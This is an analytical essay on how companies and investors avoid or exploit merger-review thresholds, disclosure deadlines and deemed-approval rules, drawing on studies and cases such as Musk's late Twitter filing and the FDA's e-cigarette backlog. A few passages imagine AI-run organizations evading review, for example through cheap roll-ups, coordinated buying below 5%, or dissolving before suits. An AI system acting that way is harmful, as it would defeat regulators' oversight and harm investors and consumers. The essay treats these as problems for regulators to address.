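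Small deals may do more harm in dialysis than in most industries. Medicare sets most of the prices, so clinics compete on quality, and poor quality can kill patients. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that a deal is harmless just because it is small.

Companies also seem to keep small deals quiet. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann examined more than 123,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011. The parties had not published the price in about 60% of them. The numbers of mergers with and without a published price rose and fell together until 2001, after which the number without one grew by nearly 50% relative to the number with one. Some law firms warn clients that announcing a deal can alert the agencies to it.

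He could still estimate some of the hidden prices because listed American companies must report how much cash they spend on acquisitions each year. If a company spent $60 million and made two purchases, one of them for a published $25 million, the other must have cost $35 million. Most of the prices he recovered this way were between $10 million and $100 million, so most of those deals would have needed a filing under the old threshold.

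### Pricing a deal to fit under the threshold

Some buyers go further and adjust a deal's price to avoid a filing. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, looked for this in 19,886 American deals announced between 2001 and early 2020. They sorted the deals into price bands $2.5 million wide and used the bands on either side of each one to estimate how many deals it should hold.

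| Price band | Expected deals | Actual deals |
|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 121 | 176 |
| Just above the threshold | 141 | 96 |

The surplus of deals below the threshold is close to the shortfall above it, as one would expect if buyers had moved deals from above to below. The bunching also moved with the threshold each year. Kepler and colleagues found no bunching at the following year's threshold or among hotel and real estate deals, which never need a filing. These checks make it unlikely that the pattern comes from a preference for round numbers or some other quirk of pricing.

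The contracts suggest how buyers kept deals below the threshold. Deals just under it were more likely to include an earnout, a later payment that depends on how the business performs. The buyer's board has to estimate the fair value of a deal with an earnout, and it can choose a method that gives a low figure. Sellers in these deals were also more likely to get cash, longer insurance cover for their directors, or a job for their chief executive, any of which might persuade them to accept a lower price.

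The evidence of harm to customers is weaker. Profit margins in the industry rose by 1.1 percentage points more after same-industry deals just below the threshold than after those just above it. But the test of retail prices used only three acquisitions, and only one of them was slightly below the threshold.

The practice also looks rare, because 55 extra deals in 19 years is about three a year. Kepler and colleagues calculate that the 55 deals equal nearly 6% of the period's 928 second requests. That comparison assumes every hidden deal would have drawn a second request, when the usual rate is 2 or 3%. For scale, they cite Wollmann's estimate that the higher threshold led to as many as 324 extra same-industry mergers a year. Most deals that escape review are small enough to do so without any manipulation.

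The agencies counter price manipulation with the HSR anti-avoidance rule, which they used against Edwards and Genesis. The rule would be much harder to use against a buyer who bargained the price down by $3 million and hired the seller's chief executive, because both are normal things to do. The agencies would have to notice the deal and then show that the purpose was to avoid a filing.

### Buying a product to stop it

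A company may want to buy a future competitor only to shut down its product, which economists call a "killer acquisition". Suppose a company's drug earns $100 million. A start-up could finish a rival drug for $10 million and earn $40 million from it, but the older drug would then earn only $50 million. The new drug is worth $30 million to the start-up, and keeping it off the market is worth $50 million to the older company, so both gain from a sale at any price in between. If the two drugs together would earn the buyer $105 million, finishing the new one would cost $10 million and add only $5 million in earnings, so the buyer drops it.

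The FTC alleged that something like this happened with Acthar, which treats infantile spasms and other rare conditions. Its maker, Questcor, had no American competitor. In 2013 it bought the American rights to Synacthen, a synthetic alternative, and did not develop it.

In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Cunningham, Ederer and Ma tested how often companies buy a potential rival to shut down its competing project. They followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies, before and after any sale. They counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of illness in the same way. After a sale, overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to continue than other purchased projects, although the two groups had looked similar before. The drop was concentrated where the buyer had few competitors. They estimate that 5.3 to 7.4% of the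 acquisitions were killer acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year.

Cunningham and colleagues checked several innocent explanations for dropping a purchased drug. The result also held for companies with just one project, where the buyer could not have been keeping only the best of several. Buying a company for its scientists seems an unlikely explanation, because only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, and they did not become more productive. The evidence also doesn't suggest that buyers were getting failing projects cheaply, since the overlapping projects showed no decline before the sale and did not sell for less on average.

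The size of the deals also points to intent. Purchases of overlapping projects, unlike other purchases, bunched just below the reporting threshold. The researchers used the higher threshold, set at $200 million in 2000, because small drug companies seldom meet the party-size test.

| Deals within 5% of the threshold | Drug reached the market | Drug discontinued |
|---|---|---|
| Just below | 1.8% | 94.6% |
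| Just above | 9.1% | 83.3% |

Based on the percentages, the groups could be as small as 56 and 66 drugs, in which case one of the 56 below the threshold and six of the 66 above it would have reached the market. The gap is statistically significant, and no similar gap appeared at a made-up threshold of $150 million, but a few different outcomes would have changed it substantially. The main result, which uses thousands of projects, is more reliable.

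It is also unclear whether killer acquisitions do harm overall. Patients lose a drug that might have worked, but some founders start companies hoping to sell them to a large one. If the law made such sales harder, there might be fewer new projects.

Regulators have the same worry about large technology companies. In February 2020 the FTC ordered Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to disclose acquisitions from the previous decade that they had not been required to report, and its staff presented the results in September 2021. The five companies had made hundreds of such deals, or more than 1,000 by Wollmann's count. They would have had to report some of these deals if the threshold had counted debts the buyer took on, deferred pay, and payments tied to later milestones.

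The FTC study surveyed these companies' purchases and had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the purchases removed a competitor. Technology companies also buy small firms to hire their engineers or to add a feature to a product. Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025) found some evidence of harm in unreported purchases of listed companies, where the parties probably could not manipulate the price. After these purchases, both the buyers and their competitors spent less on research and produced fewer patents than after reported mergers.

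### Ten small deals in place of one

A buyer can also build a large business by acquiring many small ones, which is called a roll-up. Suppose 20 clinics of equal size serve a city, and the owner of one buys ten more in separate deals for $30 million each. The buyer files nothing, because each deal is too small to require it. If the ten sellers had first combined their clinics into one company and sold it for $300 million, the buyer would normally have had to file and wait, and the agencies could have seen that one owner was about to control 55% of the city's clinics.

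Each deal also looks fairly harmless by itself. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. The ten purchases raise it by 2,750 points in total, but no single purchase raises it by more than 500, and the threshold for a large increase in Wollmann's dialysis study is about 500.

| Purchase | Buyer's share afterward | Rise in HHI | Total spent | Filing needed now? | Filing needed if purchases were added up? |
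|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 50 | $30 million | No | No |
| 4th | 25% | 200 | $120 million | No | No |
| 5th | 30% | 250 | $150 million | No | Yes |
| 10th | 55% | 500 | $300 million | No | Yes |

American rules already combine a buyer's purchases of shares in the same company, and its purchases of assets from the same seller within 180 days. A seller therefore can't easily avoid a filing by selling itself in ten parts. But the rules don't combine purchases from unrelated sellers, and a roll-up consists of such purchases.

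The best-known American case concerns U.S. Anesthesia Partners, which the private equity firm Welsh Carson created in 2012. In September 2023, 11 years after the first purchase of a practice, the FTC sued both, alleging that they had bought more than a dozen anesthesia practices in Texas, become dominant in the state's large cities and raised prices.

In May 2024 a federal judge dismissed the claims against Welsh Carson, which had reduced its holding in U.S. Anesthesia Partners to a minority stake. He was not persuaded that owning a minority stake meant the firm was still breaking the law. He let the case against U.S. Anesthesia Partners continue. Welsh Carson settled with the FTC in January 2025. It agreed to freeze its investment, keep only one seat on the company's board, get the FTC's approval before investing in anesthesia again, and give notice of some purchases of other hospital-based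 practices. The settlement did not undo the deals that built the company.

A duty to get prior approval is pre-clearance for a single company. In 2021 the FTC resumed routinely requiring companies whose mergers it had challenged to get approval for later deals of any size, for at least ten years. That October it imposed this requirement on the dialysis chain DaVita, which had tried to buy clinics in Utah. The requirement works well against roll-ups because it covers the buyer's later deals, however small, but it begins only after the FTC has challenged one of that buyer's mergers.

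A more general remedy is to count a buyer's purchases together, as in the last column of the table. *Serial acquisitions* examines such a rule using the acquisition histories of large companies. The rule would usually have triggered review at the same time as the current rules or slightly earlier, but in long series it could have triggered review several deals or years sooner. Australia, which made merger notification compulsory in 2026, adds up a buyer's purchases of similar businesses over three years. The Housing Acquisitions Review and Transparency Act, proposed in the US Congress, would treat all the homes a buyer acquires in a year as one purchase.

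Roll-ups have probably become more common since the threshold rose. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* finds that the 2001 change coincided with a shift toward repeat buyers and same-industry deals, although the pattern differed greatly between goods and services. Roll-ups are still limited because ten deals take more lawyers and more of managers' time than one. An AI-run organization that could find sellers, check their accounts and draft contracts cheaply might buy a hundred small businesses as easily as one large one. Agencies could respond with their own software, and *Serial acquisitions* suggests an automated tool that tracks totals in real time. But the tool would need data on deals that nobody now has to report, so even a one-page notice for small purchases would help.

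### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

Some technology companies have gotten most of what they wanted from a start-up without buying it. They pay to license its technology and hire its founders and many of its staff, and the start-up continues as a separate company with its old owners. Lawyers call this a "reverse acquihire".

Microsoft did this with the AI company Inflection in March 2024. It hired two of the founders and most of the staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a license. That August, Google hired the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI and licensed its technology in a deal reported at $2.7 billion. In December 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, and hired Groq's founder and other leaders. The deal was reportedly worth about $20 billion.

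All three sums are far above $535.5 million, so these companies did not rely on keeping their deals small. The HSR Act covers purchases of shares and assets. Acquiring an exclusive patent license can count as buying an asset, but hiring people or taking a non-exclusive license, which leaves the owner free to license others, generally does not. The start-up still exists and can in theory compete, but it may struggle without the people who built its product.

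A buyer may choose this structure for ordinary reasons, since it avoids the start-up's debts and legal claims, and employees can change jobs when they like. But the structure also avoids a wait of a month or more in a field where companies release new models every few weeks, and the agencies have begun to treat it as a possible gap in the rules. In March 2026 they requested comments on whether to change the HSR form and regulations to address reverse acquihires and some sales of non-exclusive licenses, according to the Congressional Research Service. They were still reviewing the comments late in the year, so a company planning such a deal had no new duty to file.

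Existing law can reach these deals if it defines a merger broadly enough. In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection because Microsoft had taken on the team and gained access to its know-how, and so had in substance acquired part of the business. The authority then cleared the deal because Inflection had not been a strong competitor. A similar American rule would have to set how many employees count as a business, and companies could avoid review by hiring just under that number.

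### Powers to call in small deals

Companies can avoid mandatory review by keeping a deal below a fixed threshold. Some countries therefore let their authorities "call in" smaller deals, or demand a review of mergers that the parties did not have to report. The American agencies can sue over such a deal, but they can't impose the HSR waiting period on it.

The European Commission tried to obtain a similar power through Article 22 of the EU's merger regulation, which lets member states refer deals to it. In March 2021 it encouraged them to refer even mergers too small for their national rules. Its first major target was the American company Illumina, the leading maker of gene-sequencing machines. Illumina had agreed to pay more than $7 billion for Grail, a developer of blood tests for cancer. Grail had no sales in Europe, so the deal could not have met a threshold based on turnover. The Commission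 feared that Illumina would deny Grail's competitors the machines they needed.

France asked the European Commission to review Illumina's purchase of Grail, other countries joined the request, and the Commission accepted in April 2021. Illumina closed the deal that August while the review was still running. The Commission prohibited the merger in 2022 and fined Illumina €432 million in 2023 for breaking the standstill. Illumina, which had also lost before the FTC, separated from Grail in June 2024.

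On 3 September 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had no power to review the merger, because a member state can't refer a deal that its own law gives it no right to examine. The judges said that companies need to be able to tell in advance whether they must notify a merger, and to whom. The ruling ended both the prohibition and the fine, but Illumina had already given up Grail.

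Illumina spent more than three years disputing a review that turned out to be unlawful, which shows the harm an unclear call-in power can do. A short time limit would reduce that harm, for example by letting an authority call in a deal only within a few months of learning about it.

The ruling did not affect national call-in powers, which several member states have. Italy used its power in 2024 when Nvidia agreed to buy Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides work among AI chips. The deal was too small to require a filing in Italy or with the Commission, but Italy could examine it under its own law and so could refer it to the Commission. Nvidia had to wait until the Commission cleared the purchase that December. Nvidia also challenged the referral in court, arguing that it was invalid because a company could not have predicted that Italy would use its power.

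## Buying shares before disclosure is due

Merger law requires a large buyer to report before acting, but American securities law lets investors who build up a stake in a listed company buy first and report later. They can generally buy in secret until they own more than 5% of the shares, and then keep buying for several days before they have to disclose the stake.

Congress created this duty in 1968. Investors who want to influence control of the company must report their stake and their plans on a form called Schedule 13D. Investors with no such aim can usually file the shorter Schedule 13G, and institutions such as banks and pension funds may have until 45 days after the end of the quarter. For more than 50 years, Schedule 13D was due ten calendar days after the buyer passed 5%. The SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) cut the deadline to five business days, effective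 February 2024. The rule does not require a buyer to stop buying shares before or after it files.

### How much a buyer can add in time

Suppose 1% of a company's shares change hands each day and a buyer takes a fifth of them. The buyer adds 0.2% of the company a day and needs 25 trading days to reach 5%. The old rule allowed ten calendar days to file, which contain about seven trading days, so the buyer could add about another 1.4% before filing. The new rule allows five business days, in which it can add 1.0%.

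| Buyer's share of daily trading | Added per day | Stake at the old deadline | Stake at the new deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| 40% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 7.0% |

A buyer that makes up a large share of a stock's trading will push up the price it pays, and other traders may notice. An AI-run organization could choose a target in seconds, but it would still need other investors to sell. The market's liquidity, meaning how much a buyer can trade without moving the price, limits its purchases, and deciding faster does little to raise that limit.

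### What activist funds disclosed

In 2011 the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz asked the SEC to shorten the window to one day, arguing that computerized trading let investors build stakes much faster than Congress had expected. *Pre-Disclosure Accumulations by Activist Investors* (Bebchuk, Brav and colleagues, 2013) tested this on about 2,000 filings from 1994 to 2007 by activist hedge funds, which buy stakes to press managers for changes. The median stake was 6.3%, and it did not grow over the period. A tenth of the funds disclosed 14.6% or more.

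Forty-five percent of the funds filed on days 8 to 10 of the ten-day period. The funds that waited longest had a smaller median stake (6.2%) than those that filed within a day (7.4%).

The likely reason is that funds do much of their extra buying at once. On the day a fund passed 5%, trading in the company's shares was about five times the usual volume. In the earlier example, a buyer that took a fifth of that volume would add 1% in a single day. Bebchuk and colleagues suggest that funds may put off crossing 5% until they find someone selling a large block. If so, cutting the window from ten days to four would reduce purchases by much less than 60%.

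Before examining the evidence, all four researchers had urged the SEC not to change the rule, and their data end in 2007. But the SEC's later figures support them. Its staff examined 2,097 filings from 2011 to 2021, leaving out late ones and those connected with mergers and similar events. In 1,669 of the 2,097, or 80%, the buyer had finished buying by what is now the deadline.

### A short window or a long one

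The case for a short window is that people who sell during it don't know a large investor is about to announce itself. The SEC found that when investors used all ten days, the share price rose by about 3% relative to the market between the new deadline and the day after the filing. Someone who sold $10,000 of shares at the start of that period missed a gain of about $300.

The SEC did not treat sales to the activist as harmful, since the activist's own work causes much of the price rise. It was more concerned about "informed bystanders", traders who learn of the coming filing and buy first. One study it cites found that the best clients of an activist's broker bought unusually large amounts of the target's shares before the filing. The SEC estimated that bystanders gained about $49 million a year from sellers during the days that the new rule cuts from the filing period. That figure assumes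 that all unusual trading by others came from informed bystanders, but some of these traders may have reacted to the same news as the activist.

The case for a long window is that it rewards investors for monitoring managers. An activist pays the full cost of its campaign but shares the benefit with every other shareholder. Suppose a campaign would cost $7.5 million and raise the value of a $2 billion company by 6%, or $120 million. A fund that can buy 6.4% before the price moves would gain $7.7 million and go ahead. If it could buy only 6.0%, it would gain $7.2 million, less than the campaign's cost, so it would drop the campaign, and the other shareholders would miss out on more than $110 million in gains.

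SEC commissioner Hester Peirce opposed the shorter deadline for this reason. According to AIMA, a hedge fund trade group, she warned that it could stop people who find mismanaged companies and try to improve them from "getting adequately compensated".

The 2023 change was probably too small to do much good or harm. The SEC's figures suggest that only about one campaign a year involved an investor buying more than a quarter of its stake after the new deadline. A one-day window would have been a harder test of the argument about rewards.

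The SEC also wanted to give filers enough time to prepare an accurate form. An AI-run organization could probably prepare one within minutes of passing 5%, so the only remaining reason to give it five days would be to reward its research.

### Elon Musk's late Twitter filing

Many investors miss the deadline. Bebchuk and colleagues found that about 10% of the activist funds filed late, even with the ten days counted as business days. The SEC put the rate among all Schedule 13D filers at about 29%.

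The best-known case is Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter shares in early 2022. The SEC alleged that he disclosed his stake 11 days late, by which time he owned 9.2%. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Elon Musk settles SEC lawsuit over Twitter disclosures, $1.5 million fine imposed*, the SEC said the delay let him buy more than $500 million of shares at artificially low prices and save $150 million. By those figures, the shares would have cost about 30% more if he had filed on time. Musk called the delay inadvertent.

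He went from 5% to 9.2% in about 21 days, or 15 trading days, buying roughly 0.3% of the company per trading day. That is not much faster than the buyer in the example. Most of the alleged advantage came from taking twice as long to disclose as the law allowed.

The SEC sued in January 2025 and asked for a fine and repayment of the $150 million. Musk argued that the agency had singled him out and violated his right to free speech, but federal judge Sparkle Sooknanan refused to dismiss the case in February 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Loses Attempt to Dismiss SEC Twitter Stake Lawsuit*, 2026). They settled in May. A trust in Musk's name agreed to pay $1.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the SEC dropped its demand for the $150 million.

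Sooknanan questioned why the SEC had settled with a trust that Musk could revoke, with him as its only trustee and beneficiary. The SEC admitted that it had never settled such a case with a trust alone. It defended the deal by citing the risk and expense of further litigation and the size of the penalty, a record for this kind of violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Defends Settlement With Musk After Judge Cites ‘Red Flags’*. It also said it had not historically recovered the money investors saved by disclosing late.

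The judge approved the settlement on 8 July 2026. She could have refused only if the terms were unreasonable enough to make a mockery of the court (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s judge has ‘significant misgivings’ about $1.5 million Twitter settlement*).

The penalty was 1% of the alleged saving. No court decided whether Musk saved $150 million, and people familiar with the settlement said the claim might have been hard to prove. But a buyer who expected to save that much and pay the same penalty would expect a net gain of $148.5 million. A shorter deadline will do little to restrain such a buyer unless the SEC can also recover the gain.

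### Derivatives and investors who act together

An investor can also profit from a rise in the share price without owning the shares, by using cash-settled derivatives. These contracts pay cash as the price changes but do not entitle the investor to any shares. An investor with 4.9% of the shares and derivatives equivalent to another 5% would gain almost as much from a price rise as the owner of 10%, and might not have to file.

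The bank that sells such a contract often buys shares to protect itself, and it still has to buy them in the market at the usual pace. But its purchases may not start the investor's disclosure period. When the contract ends, the bank may also be ready to sell those shares to the investor.

In 2022 the SEC proposed to count some holders of cash-settled derivatives as owners of the underlying shares. It dropped the proposal the next year and issued guidance instead (Shearman & Sterling, *SEC Accelerates Schedule 13D/G Filing Deadlines and Issues Guidance*, 2023). Under the guidance, such holders may already be owners under existing rules, depending on the circumstances. Investors who have to file Schedule 13D for other reasons must also disclose their derivatives. Peirce (2023), in *SEC Commissioner Peirce Declines to Support Final Rules on Beneficial Ownership*, complained that the SEC had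 not sought public comment before issuing the guidance.

Several investors could also each stay below 5%. Five funds that each buy 4% control 20% between them. If they act together, the law treats them as a group and adds up their holdings, so they would have to disclose. Once a group exists, any member's purchase counts as a purchase by the whole group, according to Jenner & Block's *SEC Amends Schedules 13D and 13G Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rules*. But funds that independently reach the same conclusion are not a group.

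CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shining a Light on Strategically Leaked Plans of Activist Investors* (2020) explains why an activist might tell other investors about its plans. Those investors can buy shares before the filing raises the price, and the activist gets friendly shareholders who may support it in a vote. The research behind the post found that some institutions looked up an unusually large number of documents about a company shortly before an activist disclosed a stake in it. Each institution tended to do this for one particular activist, which suggests tips more than good guesses.

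If many funds used the same AI system to choose investments, they could buy the same shares on the same day without any leak or agreement. Together they could gain effective control of a company while each stayed below 5%. The law on groups would probably not cover them unless the system was coordinating their purchases.

### ValueAct and the exemption for passive investors

Some buyers of minority stakes do have to wait. The HSR Act covers large purchases of voting shares as well as purchases of whole companies. A 5% stake in a $10 billion company would cost $500 million, well above the filing threshold, so the buyer would have to notify the agencies and wait 30 days before crossing that threshold. But the Act exempts stakes of less than 10% bought "solely for the purposes of investment", with no intention of taking part in the company's business decisions.

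The investment firm ValueAct relied on this exemption after the oilfield companies Halliburton and Baker Hughes announced a $35 billion merger in November 2014. It bought more than $2.5 billion of shares in the two companies without filing. The Department of Justice alleged that ValueAct had planned from the start to influence both companies and had used its access to their senior executives to try to shape the merger. The department sued in April 2016 and sought a penalty of "at least $19 million", as Fortune (2016) reported.

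ValueAct settled that July for $11 million, then a record for an HSR violation, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Obtains Record Fine and Injunctive Relief against Activist Investor*. The sum was about 0.4% of what ValueAct had spent on the shares. The settlement also barred it from using the exemption whenever it was considering influencing a company's mergers, restructuring, prices or output. Halliburton and Baker Hughes had already abandoned their merger after the department sued to block it.

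The SEC applies a different test to decide who can use the shorter Schedule 13G. It clarified its position soon after the ValueAct settlement, according to The Hedge Fund Journal's *Activism and Passivity*. An investor that talks to managers may be too active for the HSR exemption but still passive enough for Schedule 13G.

Both tests depend on the investor's intent, which outsiders can rarely see at the time of purchase. The government could infer ValueAct's plans from its dealings with executives. With an AI-run fund, investigators would need the system's instructions and records of how it chose its investments.

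### Poison pills

A company's board can impose its own limit on any investor's stake with a poison pill. If an investor exceeds the limit without the board's consent, all the other shareholders can buy new shares at a large discount, which makes exceeding it very expensive for that investor.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $20 each, and its poison pill takes effect when an investor reaches 10%. An investor acquires 10 million shares, and every other shareholder then buys one new share at $10 for each share they hold. The company now has 190 million shares worth about $15.26 each. The investor's stake falls from 10% to 5.3%, and its value drops from $200 million to about $153 million. Few investors would knowingly take that loss, so most stop just short of the limit.

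A poison pill is, in effect, a private form of pre-clearance. An investor who wants to exceed its limit must persuade the board to agree, or persuade other shareholders to replace the board, and gains nothing by buying faster. Twitter's board adopted a pill with a 15% limit in April 2022, the day after Musk's offer for the whole company became public, and agreed to sell to him ten days later.

Directors may misuse a poison pill to protect their own jobs. Boards first adopted pills in the 1980s to stop hostile takeovers, but many pills now also limit investors who want a much smaller stake than a takeover requires. Bebchuk and colleagues reported that, of 805 companies with pills, 76% had set the ownership limit at 15% or lower and 15% had set it at 10% or lower.

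Activists have another reason to object to early disclosure: a board that learns of a 5% stake sooner can adopt a poison pill before the investor buys much more. The sellers whom early disclosure was supposed to help could then lose a willing buyer. Bebchuk and colleagues therefore proposed that any shorter deadline apply only to companies whose charters forbid pills with low limits. The SEC's 2023 deadline applies whether or not a company can adopt such a pill.

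## When silence counts as approval, and when filings outnumber reviewers

Under pre-clearance, an act stays forbidden if no answer comes. An investor who gets no answer from a board with a poison pill, for example, has to stop buying. Under many official deadlines, however, the law treats an act as approved if the authority has not acted in time, which lawyers call deemed approval.

The difference matters most when officials can't get through their work. American law uses both defaults, and it also varies in what the authority can do after missing its deadline:

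| Act | Time to decide | If the authority does nothing | What it can do afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to a wireless tower | 60 days | The change may go ahead | Contest it in court |
| New rule at a stock exchange | 45 to 240 days | The rule takes effect | Change the rule by a separate procedure |
| Public sale of new shares | 20 days | The sale may go ahead | Issue a stop order, sue over false statements |
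| Large merger | 30 days | The companies may close | Sue to undo the merger |
| New drug | 10 months (a goal) | Sale stays illegal | Decide late |
| New e-cigarette | 180 days | Sale stays illegal | Decide late |

### Deadlines that favor the applicant

In 2012 Congress wanted wireless broadband built quickly and limited local governments' power to delay it. If a company asks to modify an existing tower without substantially changing its dimensions, the local government "may not deny, and shall approve" the request. In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national telecoms regulator, gave local governments 60 days to decide, not counting permitted pauses, such as time spent waiting for missing documents. If a local government misses the deadline, the company can notify it in writing and start work.

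An automatic grant is fairly safe here because Congress has already decided that these requests must succeed, so officials can usefully check only whether the change is really small. The FCC (2018) set two more of these deadlines, known as shot clocks, for small antennas on poles and buildings, where local governments have more to decide. If a local government misses one of these deadlines, the request is not granted automatically, and the company has to ask a court to order an answer.

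Treating silence as approval is more dangerous when the official must determine whether something is harmful. Congress abolished this default for new drugs in 1962, after thalidomide.

Stock exchanges need the SEC's approval for many changes to their rules. Under the U.S. Code, the SEC has 45 days from publication to approve a proposal, reject it or open proceedings, and it can extend this deadline by another 45 days. If it opens proceedings, it can take up to 240 days in total, about as long as it spent on IEX's options exchange. If the SEC misses its deadline, the exchange may use the new rule.

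Sixteen proposed rule changes were deemed approved this way in the autumn of 2025, when most of the federal government shut down for lack of funding. The SEC's *Notice of Deemed Approval of Various Proposed Rule Changes* (2025) lists the proposals, which came from 14 exchanges, and Learn Laws' *SEC Deems Approved Rule Changes from Multiple Exchanges* (2025) summarizes them. Five let exchanges in the New York Stock Exchange group buy and manage computers for traders who keep their machines in its data centers, ten allowed options on funds that hold commodities, and one expanded a program for small investors' orders.

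The SEC had opened proceedings to examine whether several of the options proposals met the law's standards, including those against manipulation, but it never issued a decision. The most likely reason is the shutdown, since nearly all the deadlines fell during it, although the SEC may have been content to let some proposals through. On 3 November it did extend its time to review 32 other proposals, mainly because of the shutdown, according to Learn Laws' *SEC Extends Review Periods for Multiple SRO Proposed Rule Changes* (2025). That was two weeks too late for the five data-center proposals, whose first 45 days had ended on 20 October.

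### Selling shares while the SEC was closed

A company that wants to sell shares to the public files a registration statement describing its business, accounts and risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, the statement takes effect 20 days after filing, whether or not anyone at the SEC has read it. Companies customarily give up this deemed approval and accept something close to pre-clearance. They insert a standard sentence, called a delaying amendment, which postpones the sale until SEC staff have finished commenting and declare the statement effective.

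They have good reasons. A company that ignored the staff's questions could face a stop order, which halts the sale. It also once had to state its share price when it filed, 20 days before anyone could buy.

When the shutdown began on 1 October 2025, SEC staff could no longer declare registration statements effective on request, according to Morrison Foerster's *What to Know About the Effect of the U.S. Government Shutdown* (2025). On 6 October the biotech company MapLight refiled its statement with a fixed price and without the delaying amendment, and it took effect 20 days later, on 26 October. MapLight sold its shares at $17 each and raised $296.3 million, including a concurrent private sale, according to its lawyers at Cooley (2025).

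On 9 October the SEC made the route easier by letting companies leave out the final price, as Goodwin's *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Updates Guidance* (2025) reported. The business travel company Navan filed the next day with a price range and raised $923.1 million at the end of the month. IFR's *US IPO market hacks the government shutdown* (2025) counted eight companies that had dropped the delaying amendment by late October. Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Week Ahead* (2025) listed five sizable offerings scheduled for the first week of November, including those of the electric aircraft maker Beta Technologies and the airline Aeromexico.

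The route was about to close for many companies anyway, because their second-quarter accounts would be too old to use after 12 November. IFR put the last practical filing date at 24 October.

By the time the government reopened after 43 days, companies had filed more than 900 registration statements of all kinds. *Corp Fin Publishes Post-Shutdown Guidance on Registration Statements* (Morrison, 2025) reproduces the staff's instructions. Companies that had dropped the delaying amendment did not have to restore it, so they could still go ahead after 20 days. The rest waited while staff worked through the backlog in the order of filing. The laws against false and misleading statements applied to all of them.

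These sales don't show that review is unnecessary. Ervine (2025), in *IPO Prices After Registration Statement Effective Under 8(a)*, thought the staff probably had few or no comments left on MapLight's statement, because the company had published it before the shutdown. Fenwick, in *SEC Allows Registration Statements to Take Effect During Government Shutdown*, expected the route to help mainly companies that had nearly finished the review. During the 2018–19 shutdown, many companies dropped the delaying amendment, but most restored it when the SEC reopened, and Ervine knew of none that had sold shares this way.

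Companies and their banks evidently feared what might happen after an unreviewed sale. MapLight warned investors that it might have to correct its prospectus or abandon the offering, and that its share price could then fall sharply. Deemed approval is less risky when the applicant has this much to lose later. These consequences would do little to deter an organization that could spend the money and dissolve before anyone sued.

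### 400 filings and 100 reviews

A surge in filings can leave an agency short of reviewers, just as a shutdown can. Suppose an agency can properly review 100 filings a month and begins to receive 400. Under deemed approval with a one-month deadline, 300 filings a month are approved without proper review. Under pre-clearance, the backlog grows by 300 a month instead.

| | Deemed approval | Pre-clearance |
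|---|---|---|
| Filings reviewed in a year | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Filings that pass unread | 3,600 | 0 |
| Backlog at the end of the year | 0 | 3,600 |
| Wait for a new filing by then | 1 month | 3 years |

The agency reviews a quarter of the filings under either rule. Deemed approval exposes the public to any harm from the filings nobody reviewed, while pre-clearance makes those applicants wait. If 5% of the filings are harmful and staff choose which to read at random, deemed approval lets about 15 harmful acts through each month. Pre-clearance stops those 15 but also holds up about 285 harmless ones.

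Choosing carefully which filings to review helps more than changing the default. Suppose staff can skim a filing in a tenth of the time a full review takes. Skimming all 400 takes as long as 40 full reviews, which leaves time for 60. If 16 of the 20 harmful filings are among the 60 that look most suspicious, staff catch 16 instead of 5. The American merger agencies already work this way. They look quickly at every filing and fully investigate about one deal in 50.

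Applicants may also cause a surge on purpose. If an agency normally receives 100 filings a month and reads them all, a company with one harmful plan could add 300 pointless filings and cut the chance that anyone reads the real one to 25%. Under pre-clearance this trick would not get the plan approved, but the company could use it to delay a competitor's application by up to three months. An agency could prevent that delay by taking one filing from each company in turn.

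A stricter deadline would not add reviewers, so staff who expect to miss it may refuse applications they haven't read, or approve them in haste, as Carpenter and colleagues' work on FDA deadlines suggests.

### Millions of e-cigarette applications

The FDA faced a far larger surge of applications in 2020. American law forbids the sale of a new tobacco product unless the FDA finds it appropriate for the protection of public health. E-cigarettes were already widely sold when the agency extended its tobacco rules to them in 2016. It let them stay on sale while their makers prepared applications, and in 2017 it postponed the deadline to 2022. Health groups sued, and a federal court ordered an earlier deadline, which was later extended to 9 September 2020 because of the pandemic. If makers applied on time, their products could generally stay on sale for up to a year during the review.

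More than 500 companies submitted applications covering over 6.5 million products. The number was so large because each combination of flavor, nicotine strength and bottle size can count as a separate product. JD Nova Group alone accounted for about 4.5 million products, or nearly 70% of the total.

The FDA could not study millions of products one by one. On 9 August 2021 it sent JD Nova a single letter refusing to accept about 4.5 million applications for scientific review because they lacked required material. Later that month it began rejecting flavored products in bulk. Reviewers looked mainly for a randomized trial or long-term study showing that a flavored product helped adult smokers quit or cut down more than a tobacco-flavored one did. If they found no such evidence, they generally did not review the rest of the application. By 9 September 2021 the FDA had acted on more than 93%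 of the applications and had denied over 946,000 flavored products.

Companies complained that the FDA had earlier suggested they might not need such studies. The Fifth Circuit agreed with them in 2024, but the Supreme Court unanimously set that decision aside in April 2025. The justices found that the FDA had not unfairly changed its standards for evidence, and sent the case back on a narrower question about the agency's refusal to consider marketing plans.

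Pre-clearance made these refusals possible because applicants had to prove their case, and the FDA could refuse an application for a missing study. If silence had meant approval after the 180 days the law gives the FDA, JD Nova's products would have become legal in March 2021, five months before the letter. The FDA might have acted sooner to prevent this, but it would have had only six months to find a lawful way to refuse millions of applications.

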